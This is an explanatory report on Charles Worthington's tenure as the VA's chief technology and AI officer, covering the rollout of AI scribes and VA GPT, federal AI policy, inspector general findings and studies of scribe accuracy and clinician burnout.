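# Charles Worthington on Generative AI at the US Department of Veterans Affairs

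## Worthington's role and the tools he spoke about

Charles Worthington is an American software developer who worked at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) from May 2017 to March 2026. He was its chief technology officer and, from about the start of 2024, also its chief AI officer. The VA pays benefits to military veterans and runs hospitals and clinics for them through the Veterans Health Administration (VHA). In Worthington's last years at the VA, the department took up generative AI, software that produces new text, images or code in response to a request. It held a prize competition, the AI Tech Sprint, for tools that write visit notes or process medical records from outside the VA. It then piloted the note-writing tools in its clinics and gave all staff a chat tool, VA GPT. Worthington often explained this work to Congress and the press.

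Before entering government, Worthington built software for private clients and worked as a strategy consultant, according to his official Department of Veterans Affairs biography. In 2013 he became a Presidential Innovation Fellow, one of the technologists the White House places in federal agencies for a limited term. He then advised the federal chief technology officer and helped create the US Digital Service, a White House unit that grew out of the failed launch of the health insurance website HealthCare.gov. He stayed there nearly three years, part of that time as acting deputy administrator, according to FedScoop's *Charles Worthington, top VA tech and AI official, departs agency*. At the VA, he first worked on ordinary digital services, guiding the relaunch of VA.gov in 2018 and the release of a mobile app in 2021.

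Worthington's second title, chief AI officer, first came up in public at a House hearing in February 2024, according to GovCIO Media's *VA Taps CTO Charles Worthington With Dual AI Chief Role*. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 had required federal agencies to name a chief AI officer, and the VA gave the job to Worthington, who was already its chief technology officer.

Worthington announced his departure on LinkedIn on March 12, 2026. MeriTalk's *VA CTO CAIO Charles Worthington Departs Agency* (2026) reported that the department named George Waddington acting chief technology officer and Kimberly McManus, who had been Worthington's deputy for AI, acting chief AI officer. In his farewell post, Worthington said he had helped expand access to generative AI from under 1% of VA employees to all of them in a single year, give decision support tools to 110,000 clinicians,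 and give AI note-takers to more than 2,500 health care providers. These figures cover access and don't show how many people use the tools or to what effect.

He did not name his next employer, and later news coverage has not named one either. In September, after Worthington left, Robles (2026) reported in *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots* that the VA planned to widen use of the note-taking tool and was seeking a department-wide contract.

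### Who did what

Worthington had a smaller part in the VA's clinical AI tools than FedScoop implied by calling him the architect of the department's AI program. He told an interviewer in October 2024 that about five full-time employees worked on AI under him, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA's head of AI sees his role as a 'bridge'*. He reported to the chief information officer, advised the department's leaders on AI and coordinated its AI projects through a governance council. VHA, meanwhile, had gathered several technology offices into a new Digital Health Office, which took in much of the National AI Institute (NAII), VHA's own group for AI in health care. By Worthington's account, this office chose among possible uses, helped launch and run the pilots, and would have a big part in managing their risks.

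The same division showed whenever he testified. At the February 2024 hearing he sat with Gil Alterovitz, who directed NAII and was VHA's own chief AI officer. In September 2025 he sat with Evan Carey, NAII's acting director. The transcript of the second hearing, the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *Advancing VA Care Through Artificial Intelligence* (2025), shows the limits of his knowledge. Nikki Budzinski, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, asked how the department would judge whether its note-taking pilot had succeeded. Worthington referred the question to Carey, who named user acceptance, veterans' trust and the tool's overall performance. When Budzinski asked for targets on clinicians' workload, Carey promised to send specifics later.

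Worthington was himself responsible for security approvals, vendor contracts, the department's public list of AI uses and the chat tool for staff. When he spoke about clinical results, he was mostly reporting the work of VHA colleagues, who supplied 82% of the AI uses on that list.

### How scribes and chat tools work

The clinical tool he discussed most was the ambient scribe, which records a conversation between clinician and patient and drafts a medical note from it. Budzinski described the VA's pilot as opt-in, so the patient has to agree before the clinician switches the tool on. Speech recognition software transcribes the conversation, and a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce new text, drafts the note from the transcript. The model can also suggest codes, the standard labels for diagnoses and procedures. The clinician then reads, corrects and signs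 the draft, and the signed version goes into the patient's record.

The VA already used speech recognition for dictation, but dictation only records what a doctor chooses to say. An AI scribe has to pick out the medically relevant parts of an unscripted conversation and organize them. It may hallucinate, presenting false or invented content as fact, such as a symptom the patient never mentioned. It may also omit something the patient did say. The clinician's review is meant to catch both kinds of error, but omissions are probably harder to spot because a well-written note can seem complete even when a fact is missing.

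In September 2025, Tom Barrett, the subcommittee's Republican chairman, asked whether the VA deletes the recording after transcription. Worthington said that the department had procedures for this but that he did not have the details in front of him, and he offered to send them.

A chat tool requires much more work from the user, who types an instruction and pastes in whatever text the answer should draw on. A doctor might paste in five old notes and ask for a one-page history. VA GPT, which runs on the department's own network, is one such tool. In his written testimony, Worthington presented it as a help with basic administration, such as drafting emails and summarizing documents or meeting notes. Clinicians have also used chat tools in patient care. U.S. Medicine reported that the VA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, found that the department had failed to acknowledge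 the extent to which providers were doing so.

This makes a chat tool harder to test than a scribe. A scribe's developer sets the instructions in advance, and each note has one source, so an evaluator can check a batch of notes against their recordings. In a chat tool, both the instructions and the source change with every user. The summary of those five old notes may reflect them accurately and still miss a drug allergy recorded in a sixth note that the doctor did not paste in.

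### The rules he worked under

The VA adopted its Trustworthy AI framework in July 2023, before Worthington became chief AI officer. Under its six principles, an AI tool should serve a clear purpose, work well without causing harm, keep data private and secure, treat people fairly, be transparent and understandable to staff and veterans, and be monitored, with someone accountable for it. The framework began in NAII and carried its name when Alterovitz (2023) presented it that May. Denis McDonough, then the secretary of veterans affairs, later announced it for the whole department, as MeriTalk's *VA Launches New Trustworthy AI Framework* reported. In *Artificial Intelligence at VA*, his written testimony for the February hearing, Worthington (2024) told Congress that the department had created the guardrails it needed through the framework. That was a strong claim, because the principles are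 general and someone still has to decide, for example, how many errors in a draft note are too many.

Federal policy added more specific duties. Executive Order 14110 required the VA to appoint a chief AI officer and run the AI Tech Sprint. In April 2025, under President Trump, the Office of Management and Budget, which sets management policy for federal agencies, issued a new memorandum, M-25-21. In the document, titled *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, Vought (2025), the office's director, told agencies to adopt AI faster and to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact AI". A use of AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety, even if a human oversees the decision.

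Before deploying a high-impact tool, an agency must test it against the outcomes expected in real use. The agency must also write an impact assessment covering the tool's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, and its possible effects on privacy and civil rights. After deployment, the agency must monitor the tool, train the people who oversee it, and provide remedies or appeals for people affected by its decisions, according to the law firm Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. An agency must stop using a high-impact tool that does not meet the requirements.

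It is debatable whether a scribe is high-impact. A draft note only records a visit, but the next doctor may choose a treatment based on it. Pilots are exempt from the minimum safeguards if they are small and short and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The agency should still apply the safeguards where practicable and let patients and staff opt in or out where possible. From April 2025 until he left, Worthington was the VA official who could certify such pilots. He could also waive individual safeguards for a particular tool after a written risk assessment, and he could not delegate that decision.

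Worthington welcomed the new policy in an internal email, which the Department of Veterans Affairs (2025) released under the Freedom of Information Act. He told colleagues that the memorandum "gives us clear direction". He wrote that his office would help the owners of AI projects meet the streamlined requirements and would look for ways to speed up the most promising projects.

Carol Harris of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, told the September 2025 hearing that 64% of the VA's 229 AI uses in 2024 were high-impact, and 72% of those in VHA. Harris put the 2023 total at 40, which makes the growth look steeper than it was. Worthington had testified that the department was tracking over 100 uses in 2023, of which 40 were in operation, and Harris appears to have counted only those 40. The 2025 list has 367 entries.

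Agencies had one year, until April 3, 2026, to document that their high-impact uses met the minimum practices. Worthington told Congress in September 2025 that the VA aimed to bring all of its high-impact uses up to standard in the next 12 months. He announced his departure three weeks before the April deadline.

### A bridge to ordinary software

In his 2024 testimony, Worthington called AI a "generational shift" in how computer systems work and compared it with cloud computing and the rise of smartphones. He went further in his farewell post, quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s top tech and AI official announces departure*, where he described "the most important technology shift since the Internet" and said it was still in its early stages.

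Worthington told Nextgov/FCW in October 2024 that within ten years, features that people now call AI would probably be part of most software, and nobody would think of them as a separate kind of technology. He said chief AI officers were there to help "bridge" the time until then, mainly by updating the government's procedures for managing technology. In an interview earlier that year, FedScoop's *VA’s technical infrastructure is ‘on pretty good footing,’ CAIO and CTO says*, he explained that those procedures needed work because an AI system produces a best guess, and agencies were still developing ways to check that such a system works well.

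Worthington thought the harder problem was fitting AI into the software the VA already had. The department runs roughly a thousand systems, some decades old. He told FedScoop that a predictive model typically produces a number, which someone then has to get into the program a nurse or claims processor is already using. Most AI tools in 2024 were in "a different window", so staff had to switch back and forth. He thought that integrating AI with the existing software would be one of the biggest challenges of the next ten years, and that it depended on making the older systems easier to change.

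Legislators drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same facts. At the September 2025 hearing, Budzinski called the focus on AI a distraction for a department with "a crumbling IT infrastructure". Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, described 172 VA facilities as 172 silos and said staff at several sites had told him they lacked the infrastructure for AI. Harris added that the VA had 26 open recommendations from auditors on managing its technology, had cut 931 technology staff and had asked for almost $300 million less for the coming year.

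Worthington's "pretty good footing" of 2024 is hard to reconcile with all this. He had based it on the move to cloud computing and the purchase of commercial software, neither of which helps much at a hospital whose older programs can't work with a new tool. When Luttrell pressed him, he agreed that the lack of standard systems was a challenge. But he didn't think AI should wait until the VA had fixed it, because suppliers would soon build AI into everything the department bought, "whether we are ready or not". His remedy was a set of standard tools that every site could use, such as VA GPT. That addresses Luttrell's complaint about unequal access, but it does less for the problem Worthington himself had described in 2024, since a chat tool that staff must paste text into gives them another window to work in.

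## Scribes and record processing as a remedy for clinician burnout

Worthington presented AI scribes as a response to clinician burnout. He told Nextgov/FCW in October 2024 that the best way to introduce any technology was to start with a problem and then work out which technology fits it. He said burnout was one of the VA's most important problems and had led the department to test scribes. He claimed only that a scribe could take on "some of the grunt work" of writing a note and might make it "a little bit faster and less tedious". He went further in his written statement to Congress in September 2025, saying scribes had "the potential to transform health care", partly by reducing the burden on clinicians.

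At a September 2025 hearing of the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, Worthington also discussed how the VA should buy such tools. According to the transcript, Sheila Cherfilus-McCormick, a Florida Democrat, asked how confident he was that the VA could standardize AI after struggling for years to standardize its medical records. Worthington answered that the department had to experiment before committing to one solution. He said it was running "structured pilots" to decide what to purchase and, once it had decided, did not want "every medical center buying its own version of the same product".

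If the VA buys scribes because its clinicians are burned out, it needs evidence from the pilots that scribes reduce burnout, or at least paperwork. Evidence that the software works and that people like it would not be enough to tell whether it reduces burnout.

Paperwork is also only one cause of burnout. In GovCIO Media & Research's *VA Tech Sprints Eye AI to Tackle Clinician Burnout*, Shereef Elnahal, who led VHA at the time of the AI Tech Sprint, said clinicians were often overworked with patients and spent a lot of time behind terminals. A scribe helps only with the time at terminals, and if managers fill the saved time with extra appointments, the patient load gets heavier.

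### The AI Tech Sprint

Executive Order 14110 required the VA to hold three-month competitions for AI tools that would improve veterans' health care. The department launched the AI Tech Sprint in 2023 with two tracks, and Worthington presented both to Congress as ways to address burnout. One track was for ambient scribes. The other dealt with records from community care, the treatment veterans receive from providers outside the VA. Those records can arrive on paper, and a VA clinician has to find the few facts that matter in them. Competitors had to build software to read the documents and condense them into key points.

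The VA planned to award $1 million in prizes and set aside nearly $1 million more for contracts and software licenses. GovCIO Media & Research counted 152 teams and ten winners across both tracks. The scribe companies demonstrated their products in a VA setting at the department's innovation center in Orlando. Elnahal said the competition allowed "an apples-to-apples comparison" between products. Carolyn Clancy, another senior VHA official, thought it would also help the VA write better contracts. She said the vocabulary of AI was still immature, so the department and a supplier could use the same words and mean different things.

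Accounts of who won the sprint are confusing because some treat the prizes and the later contracts as the same thing. In July 2024 the VA announced plans to give contracts to Abridge, a scribe company, and Nuance, a speech recognition company owned by Microsoft. Fox, in *VA awards Abridge and Nuance AI contract to help reduce burnout*, called them two winners of the sprint, which fits a list of ten winners. Fierce Healthcare's *VA plans to roll out Abridge and Knowtex AI tech* described Abridge as one of only two winners, and Knowtex, a smaller company, as a finalist. Knowtex (2025) said it was one of the top three winners for scribes.

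The records track led to much less. The 2025 contracts and the department-wide 2026 contract were all for scribes. In GovCIO Media & Research's *VA Moves AI Beyond Pilots to Improve Veteran Care*, Kimberly McManus, the acting chief AI officer, mentioned extracting information from paper records as one of the early uses that the VA had since moved beyond, but she did not connect that work to the sprint or its winners.

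Worthington still wanted the capability. When Morgan Luttrell asked him in September 2025 about the VA's scattered data, he said the aim was to get the right information to the person who needs it. He said he was excited about search and summarization, among other things, and that the VA was "actively investing" in it.

### From two contracts to a national rollout

Elnahal had expected the pilots to take months rather than years, but the first one did not start until 15 months after the suppliers were chosen. Nuance never received a final contract, and Knowtex took its place. The VA signed with Abridge on June 23, 2025, in a deal worth up to $5,369,500 with all options, according to OrangeSlices AI's *VA Digital Health Office inks contract for AI-enabled COTS Scribe Solution* (2025). Knowtex said its own contract was worth $15 million.

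The contracts also addressed Worthington's complaint about AI tools that sit in a separate window. According to the contracting notice quoted by Fierce Healthcare, the tools had to let clinicians start a recording without typing in the patient's details and get the draft note into the health record without copying and pasting.

Worthington told Congress in September 2025 that the pilot would begin that fall at ten sites, and it started in October. DistilINFO's *Introduction to VA's AI Scribe Initiative* listed five sites for Knowtex (Dallas, East Orange, Kansas City, Loma Linda and Miami) and five for Abridge (Erie, Marion, Prescott, San Francisco and Wilmington). The VA said it would compare suppliers, ways of working and clinicians' satisfaction before choosing a product for the whole department, according to ABC15's *VA tests AI program at Prescott clinic*. Kaeli Yuen, a physician who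 was the AI product lead in Worthington's office, presented the pilot at an industry event as an answer to doctors' "overwhelming documentation burden", as MeriTalk's *VA Working to Reduce Administrative Burden With AI Pilots* reported.

The VA soon moved to expand scribes beyond the pilot. *Ambient Scribe Enterprise IDIQ* (2025), a notice posted on October 30, 2025, the month the pilot began, asked companies for information about a department-wide contract. The notice was only market research, and federal purchasing is slow enough to justify an early start. But by mid-December the department was planning to bring scribes to all its medical centers during 2026, according to the Military.com article *VA Doctors Can Finally Look You in the Eye* (2025). The Orlando VA Health Care System (2026), which was not one of the ten pilot sites, announced its scribe on January 27. Montana VA scheduled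 a limited start for March 2.

Around the same time, the VA hired two software firms, Rise8 and Thoughtworks, to turn the pilot into a product the whole health system could use, as ExecutiveBiz's *Rise8, Thoughtworks Secure VA Contract to Support Ambient Scribe AI Rollout* reported. The formal competition for the department-wide contract opened on March 20, eight days after Worthington announced he was leaving, and bids were due April 6, according to HigherGov's *Ambient Scribe Enterprise IDIQ* (2026).

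Use grew quickly from there. In his farewell post in March, Worthington wrote that more than 2,500 providers had access. In late June, Chuck Ritter, who manages Abridge's work with the VA, said the company was about to record its 400,000th VA visit, after starting from zero in January and February, according to *How the country's largest health system is scaling ambient AI at speed*, a sponsored article in Becker's Hospital Review. The same article reports that 55% of primary care clinicians at the Memphis VA were using the tool. *Abridge Wins Seat on $775.7M VA Enterprise Contract* (Pennic, 2026) reports that Abridge was working in more than 75 medical centers by September.

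One larger figure is unreliable. The Military.com article said that the VA had piloted the scribe "with more than 800,000 veterans over six months". But it also said that the pilot started in October, and it was published on December 17, so the pilot could not have run for six months. The 800,000 may be the number of veterans the pilot sites serve.

### One contract, many buyers

The September 2026 contract has a ceiling of $775.72 million over five years, or about $155 million a year. The two 2025 contracts totaled roughly $20 million. The ceiling is only the most the VA can spend, and the final cost depends on the number of orders.

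Pennic reported that the ceiling covers several competing suppliers, and that individual medical centers and regional networks place their own orders. This is quite different from what Worthington described. The VA has bought once in the sense that it ran one competition for everybody, but a medical center in Ohio and another in Texas can still choose different scribes. The department may therefore end up supporting, auditing and training people on several scribe products.

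There are good reasons to allow this. The VA is still moving from its old health record system to a new one, and a scribe has to work with both. Abridge says its product does. Having several suppliers also protects the department if one raises its prices or falls behind. In its AI strategy of October 2025, which Worthington's office worked on while he was chief AI officer, the VA was less certain about standardization than he had sounded before Congress a few weeks earlier. With AI, the VA wrote, "we often do not yet know what should be standardized" (quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *VA AI strategy says early use cases will inform adoption*, 2025). The strategy also let local sites use approved tools where headquarters could not yet offer something similar (VA, 2025).

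### Do scribes reduce burnout?

Congress had already required the VA to try human scribes through the MISSION Act of 2018, which set up a two-year pilot in emergency departments and specialty clinics. The results to be reported included efficiency, waiting times and patient satisfaction, which reflect how many patients a clinic can handle more than how its clinicians feel.

The most striking burnout result for AI scribes comes from outside the VA. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, researchers surveyed clinicians at six US health systems in 2024, before they began using a scribe and again 30 days later. According to a summary in JUCM, an urgent care journal, the share of the 263 clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%. Clinicians also spent 0.90 fewer hours a week catching up on notes after work and rated the mental effort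 of writing notes 2.64 points lower on a ten-point scale.

A drop of 13 percentage points is large for a saving of 54 minutes a week. The lower mental effort may explain part of it, since a clinician who no longer has to listen and type at once could feel better without saving much time. The study's design could also explain part of it. Every participant used the scribe, so there was no comparison group. The clinicians were volunteers recruited by their employers' digital health leaders, and some probably signed up because they were especially tired of writing notes. Thirty days is also too short to tell whether the relief lasts.

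Randomized trials include the comparison group that was missing, and their results are more modest. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors at UCLA Health to one of two scribes or to their usual way of working for two months. Doctors using Nabla spent 9.5% less time on each note than the comparison group. Doctors using Microsoft's DAX Copilot, which came from Nuance, the company the VA had picked in 2024 and then dropped, saved no statistically significant amount of time. This result supports Worthington's insistence on testing products before buying them, because two scribes designed for the same job can perform differently in the clinic.

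Afshar and colleagues (2025) measured burnout itself in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Improve Health Practitioner Well-Being*. They gave Abridge's scribe to 66 clinicians at UW Health in Wisconsin in staggered groups, and compared those using it with those still waiting. Scores for exhaustion and disengagement improved by 0.44 points, a statistically significant change, while professional fulfillment did not clearly improve. There is now fair evidence that a scribe can relieve burnout somewhat, and some of it concerns a product the VA uses. The benefit may not carry over to VA clinicians, who have older software and sicker patients.

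VA officials and their supporters have tended to answer that question with figures from elsewhere. Tom Barrett opened the September 2025 hearing by saying that scribes save providers an average of two or three hours a week. The VA's pilot had not begun, so that figure could not have come from the VA. In March 2026 the VA Southern Nevada Healthcare System's *Transforming care through conversation VA's Ambient AI Scribe initiative* (2026) listed two minutes saved per appointment among the scribe's proven benefits, but that figure also came from outside the VA.

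Worthington also cited evidence about a different tool when Nikki Budzinski asked whether the VA was measuring the burden on clinicians in the scribe pilot. He added to his colleague's reply that 68% of users surveyed about VA GPT, a chat tool, reported greater job satisfaction. Those users worked across the whole department, and the survey provided no evidence about scribes.

### The work of checking the notes

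Budzinski mainly objected that a scribe creates work as well as saving it. Clinicians have to explain the tool to veterans, make sure its notes are accurate, and report problems. She called this "a massive burden on providers".

Evan Carey, of NAII, replied that VHA had designed the pilot with clinicians from the first day and was still talking to them about how to balance these demands. He said the VA was measuring clinicians' burden through surveys and direct feedback. But without the target she had asked for, it is hard to say what result would have counted as a failure.

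The UCLA trial is relevant to the part of Budzinski's objection that concerns time. The researchers measured time spent in the note, which includes correcting the draft, so the 9.5% reduction already accounts for that work. More recently, Wong (2026), in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*, summarized a study in which scribe use was associated with modestly less documentation time and longer notes. The clinician who signs a longer note may still save time, but every later clinician has more to read, which is the problem the sprint's other track was supposed to solve.

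Accuracy is harder to judge from what the VA and its suppliers have said. Ritter described two checks on quality. Clinicians can rate a note or comment on it, which Abridge and the VA's contract team use to adjust the system, and a national VA team audits a sample of notes. He said that Abridge consistently ranked first for overall quality, but he was speaking for Abridge. Even the top-ranked scribe could make too many mistakes, because a ranking doesn't show how often drafts contain false statements or leave out something important.

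The first of Ritter's checks relies on busy clinicians to report faults, which also confirms what Budzinski had said about such reporting. If a clinician just corrects an error and moves on to the next patient, there is no record of it.

Explaining the tool to veterans seems to have been easier than she feared. The VA surveyed 75 veterans about scribes, and 71% had no concerns. Richard Kynion, the clinical lead for the VA's network in California, Nevada and Hawaii, said acceptance was "almost universal", which surprised him given how personal the conversations can be.

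The VA leaders in the Becker's Hospital Review article talked about how fast the scribe had spread but gave no figures for clinician burnout or time saved. James McLain, who runs the Milwaukee VA Medical Center, gave a different reason for adopting it. He had been "somewhat terrified" that the VA would fall behind, because newly trained clinicians now expect a scribe and might go to work elsewhere. That is a sensible reason to buy one, whether or not it reduces burnout.

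## Chat tools for all staff and the dispute over accuracy

Worthington also worried that the whole department would fall behind. He wanted to give every VA site standard tools such as VA GPT because, in his view, AI was arriving "whether we are ready or not." In an early 2025 interview with MeriTalk, he predicted that most federal employees would have access to generative AI within three to five years, "and it'll be weird if you don't." He thought the separate chat window was probably temporary.

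An official chatbot has a practical use even if it is only a stopgap, because without an approved tool some employees would probably paste their work into a public one. Librarians at the Department of Veterans Affairs told staff in an undated guide that new products appear every week and "It's impossible for VA to vet them all." They listed two approved tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot.

### From pilot to every desk

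The VA started in 2024 with two chat tools built with Microsoft's help. One was a general chatbot, and the other let staff upload documents and ask questions about them, according to Nihill in *VA staffers are piloting two chatbots for internal use*. Kaeli Yuen, of Worthington's office, said the tools helped with administrative work such as summarizing documents, writing emails and drafting performance reviews. She admitted that the chat tool lacked features the team wanted, "but we went forward and let people play with it anyway". Employees then showed the team new uses for it. That is a sensible way to learn what office software is good for, but it also let VA employees, many of whom are clinicians, decide what the tool was for.

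By early 2025 the pilot had grown from about 1,000 users to about 4,000. In his written statement to the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs that September, Worthington put the number at over 85,000. That was roughly a fifth of the VA's more than 400,000 employees.

Worthington gave conflicting accounts of staff access that day. He told the hearing that all VA employees "now have access" to a secure generative AI tool, but his written statement listed access for 100% of staff as a goal for the next 12 months. The VA may have finished opening up VA GPT after his staff drafted the written statement. In its AI strategy, published a few weeks later, the VA described employees' access to general-purpose AI tools as "limited", perhaps because the strategy also covered meeting summaries and coding tools, which fewer people had. The OIG treated VA GPT and Copilot Chat as available to all staff when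 it reviewed them that winter.

MeriTalk reported that VA GPT had reached 95,000 users by February 2026. That is slow growth for a tool open to all staff, although some employees may have preferred Copilot Chat.

Worthington's other success story was GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code to programmers as they work. He told Congress that the VA had expanded it from a pilot to more than 2,000 developers, including employees and contractors. He said it sped up work on VA.gov, including features that help veterans refill prescriptions and apply for benefits.

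### Hours saved, by the users' own estimate

Worthington cited staff surveys in support of both tools. VA GPT users reported saving an average of 2.5 hours a week, and over 80% said it made them more efficient, up from 72% in the early pilot. Of those users, 68% were more satisfied with their jobs, and he told the hearing that 73% could spend more time fully using their professional skills. Developers said GitHub Copilot saved them over eight hours a week.

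He did not tell Congress how many people had answered or what share of users they were. The share matters because someone who tried VA GPT twice and gave up is less likely to fill in a survey about it. The hours saved are also guesses, since users have to imagine how long an email, for example, would have taken to write without help.

If all 85,000 users saved 2.5 hours a week, the VA gained over 210,000 hours a week, equal to the work of about 5,300 full-time employees. A gain that large should lead to shorter queues or more finished work, but Worthington offered no such measure for VA GPT.

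The VA's own figures are also hard to reconcile. According to ExecutiveGov's *VA Publishes AI Adoption Strategy to Enhance Veteran Services*, some users of the early pilots, which included both VA GPT and GitHub Copilot, saved up to ten hours a month. Worthington's average for VA GPT alone comes to nearly 11 hours a month, and his figure for developers comes to about 35. The strategy may have used older results. In an April 2025 email, Worthington put the saving from the coding pilot at just over four hours a week per respondent, half of what he told Congress five months later. The increase could reflect better software or more practice, or only a different group of respondents.

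In June 2026 Richelle Gibson, a deputy director in another VA office, repeated the eight-hour figure without tying it to the survey. She told an industry event that technology staff averaged eight hours a week "they're not spending on coding", MeriTalk reported. The surveys are reasonable evidence that many users like these tools, but weak evidence of how much time the VA saves and no evidence of whether the tools' answers are correct.

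### From "measured" to "aggressive"

In February 2024, Worthington told Congress that the VA was "taking a measured approach" as it began to scale AI. In September 2025, he said the department would "aggressively deploy this new technology while remaining committed to strong controls". FedScoop echoed this wording in its headline, *VA leader eyes ‘aggressive deployment’ of AI as watchdog warns of challenges*.

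The administration had changed in between, and Worthington's emails show him adjusting quickly. In February 2025, after the vice president gave a speech on AI, he wrote that he wanted the VA's AI practitioners to know that "they should not slow down". In April he summed up the new federal AI policy in *Seeking your concurrence on AI message to agency AI leaders* (2025), an email to two senior officials. He told them to "be aggressive in seizing AI opportunity" while putting "common sense safeguards" on tools in the most sensitive areas, such as benefit decisions and health care.

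Worthington was asking those officials to approve a message to staff, so he had reason to echo the administration's language. He had also promised controls in both years. The change was mainly in pace, which matters when the methods for checking a tool are unfinished, as he had said they were in 2024.

### How Worthington expected to catch errors

Worthington told FedScoop in June 2024 that ways of checking an AI system's "best guess" were still being developed. He said the VA was building a framework for using such systems safely while already trying to take advantage of them. He also wanted staff to learn the tools' limitations.

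He sounded more confident in September 2025. Nikki Budzinski reminded him that the OIG had found that an automated tool for benefits claims did not effectively help staff assign the right dates, and asked how he planned to measure the accuracy of AI tools. Worthington answered that the VA would document every use of AI and its owner, so that VHA colleagues could follow up regularly. He also stressed testing before deployment and continuous monitoring afterward. He thought the VA's health system was "particularly well designed to monitor for those sorts of things", since it already did so for care that didn't involve AI.

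This explains who should look for errors, but not how to measure them or how many would be too many. It also suits a single-task device better than it suits VA GPT, whose owner is responsible for whatever tens of thousands of people type into it.

At the same hearing, Budzinski asked about using AI tools for something other than their intended purpose, and Carol Harris of the Government Accountability Office (GAO) said the risks would be significant. GAO's *Key AI Practices Could Help Address Challenges* (2025) also warned that the source of the information an AI system uses may not always be clear or accurate. Worthington had presented VA GPT to Congress as a tool for "basic administrative tasks". A month later, the OIG began to examine how clinicians were using it.

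### Clinicians at the chat window

The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a memorandum released on January 15, reported that VHA had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. The people introducing chat tools for clinical use had not coordinated with VHA's National Center for Patient Safety. The OIG found the problem serious enough to publish this warning before it finished its review. Task & Purpose, a military news site, noted that the memorandum included no specific cases in which patient safety was put at risk.

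Part of this criticism applies to Worthington's office. The inspectors wrote that an "informal collaboration" between NAII's acting director and Worthington, then the chief AI officer, drove the VA's work on AI for health care. They also quoted a July 2023 bulletin in which NAII and Worthington's technology office warned that generative AI brought "new risks and unknown consequences" for veterans' privacy and safety. More than two years later, the guidance on using VA GPT in clinical settings was still a draft.

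The VA Office of Inspector General published its full findings in June 2026 in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). Two VHA employees had built an app where colleagues could share prompts, the instructions that users type into a chat tool. Inspectors classified 79 of the app's 135 prompts as clinical. Of those, 56 were for writing clinical notes, 17 were for summarizing patient information and six were for other purposes.

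Clinical use may make up less than 59% of all chat use at the VA, because people choose which prompts to share, and a doctor who has perfected a template for a note has more reason to post it than someone who asked for a polite email. The OIG said there was no way to measure how widely clinicians used the tools in patient care. But the prompts show that clinical use was more than an occasional lapse, and the VA had encouraged it. NAII and Worthington's team gave presentations on generative AI in health care and shared instructions for writing clinical documentation with VA GPT. They did not review or test the prompts that staff shared.

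The VA treated the ambient scribe as high-impact AI and applied the federal safeguards to it. It did not classify VA GPT or Copilot Chat as high-impact, so it did not have to apply the safeguards to them. A doctor could paste the transcript of a visit into VA GPT, ask for a note, and get much the same result as from the scribe, without any of those safeguards.

The federal definition of high-impact AI depends on what people use a system for, and a chat tool has many uses. Most are harmless, and writing a thank-you letter should not require an impact assessment. The VA could have kept the light rules for office work and set stricter ones for clinical notes.

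### A search engine or a scribe?

VA leaders told the inspectors that using a chat tool was like using a search engine and emphasized the individual user's responsibility. The OIG did not name these leaders, so it is unclear whether Worthington was one of them.

The inspectors called the comparison flawed. They argued that a search engine finds links to websites, while a chat tool combines and transforms its sources into new text, such as an entry for a patient's record. At the time of the review, neither chat tool could search the web, though VHA has since said that Copilot Chat can.

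The comparison is reasonable for a doctor who asks a general question about a drug and then checks the answer. It fails for notes and summaries, which made up 73 of the 79 clinical prompts. A clinician who asks for a summary of a long record wants to avoid reading all of it, but can't tell what the summary leaves out without reading the full record.

One unnamed AI leader also cited policy, saying the guidance was to minimize unnecessary bureaucracy and "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". The OIG agreed that this was consistent with the White House's April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21. But the memorandum also told agencies to manage risks in proportion to the expected harm, and the inspectors thought VA leaders had overlooked that requirement. Worthington himself had named health care as an area for safeguards in an email that April.

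Kimberly McManus, who took over as acting chief AI officer, gave a better argument for moving fast. She said in September 2026 that there is also a "risk of not deploying technology", GovCIO Media & Research reported. A doctor with 15 minutes and a 300-page record may miss something that a chat tool would have found. Whether the tool makes patients safer overall depends on how often it is wrong and how often the doctor would be wrong without it.

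### How often the tools are wrong

The OIG had no error rate for VA GPT or Copilot Chat. It relied on a study from outside the VA, which Elham Asgari and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. The researchers tested how well a language model wrote clinical notes. They found hallucinations in 1.5% of the sentences and judged 44% of these hallucinations to be major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. The model also left out 3.5% of the sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17% of those omissions were major.

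About 0.66% of sentences contained a major hallucination. If such errors were spread randomly across sentences, roughly one in eight 20-sentence notes would contain at least one before the clinician checked it.

Error rates at the VA could be higher or lower, because Asgari and colleagues used their own prompts. The OIG cited their work partly because it showed how much the prompt affects the errors, which supports the inspectors' case for testing the prompts that VA staff share. But doctors also make mistakes in notes they write themselves, and the OIG did not compare those mistakes with the errors in AI output.

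The best place to look for harm at the VA would be the Joint Patient Safety Reporting system, where staff file about 180,000 reports of medical errors and near misses a year. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none.

The VA had been using AI in colonoscopies at more than 100 facilities since at least early 2024, and it is hard to believe that no AI tool had ever contributed to an incident or a near miss. The reporting system had no category for AI. Suppose a chat tool drops a drug allergy from a summary, the doctor copies the summary into the record, and a colleague later prescribes the drug. The safety manager would probably report a medication error, and nothing in the record would show that a chat tool had written the summary. The patient safety center's AI lead told the inspectors that tracing such cases was "very tricky" and that "We don't have the best answer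 yet."

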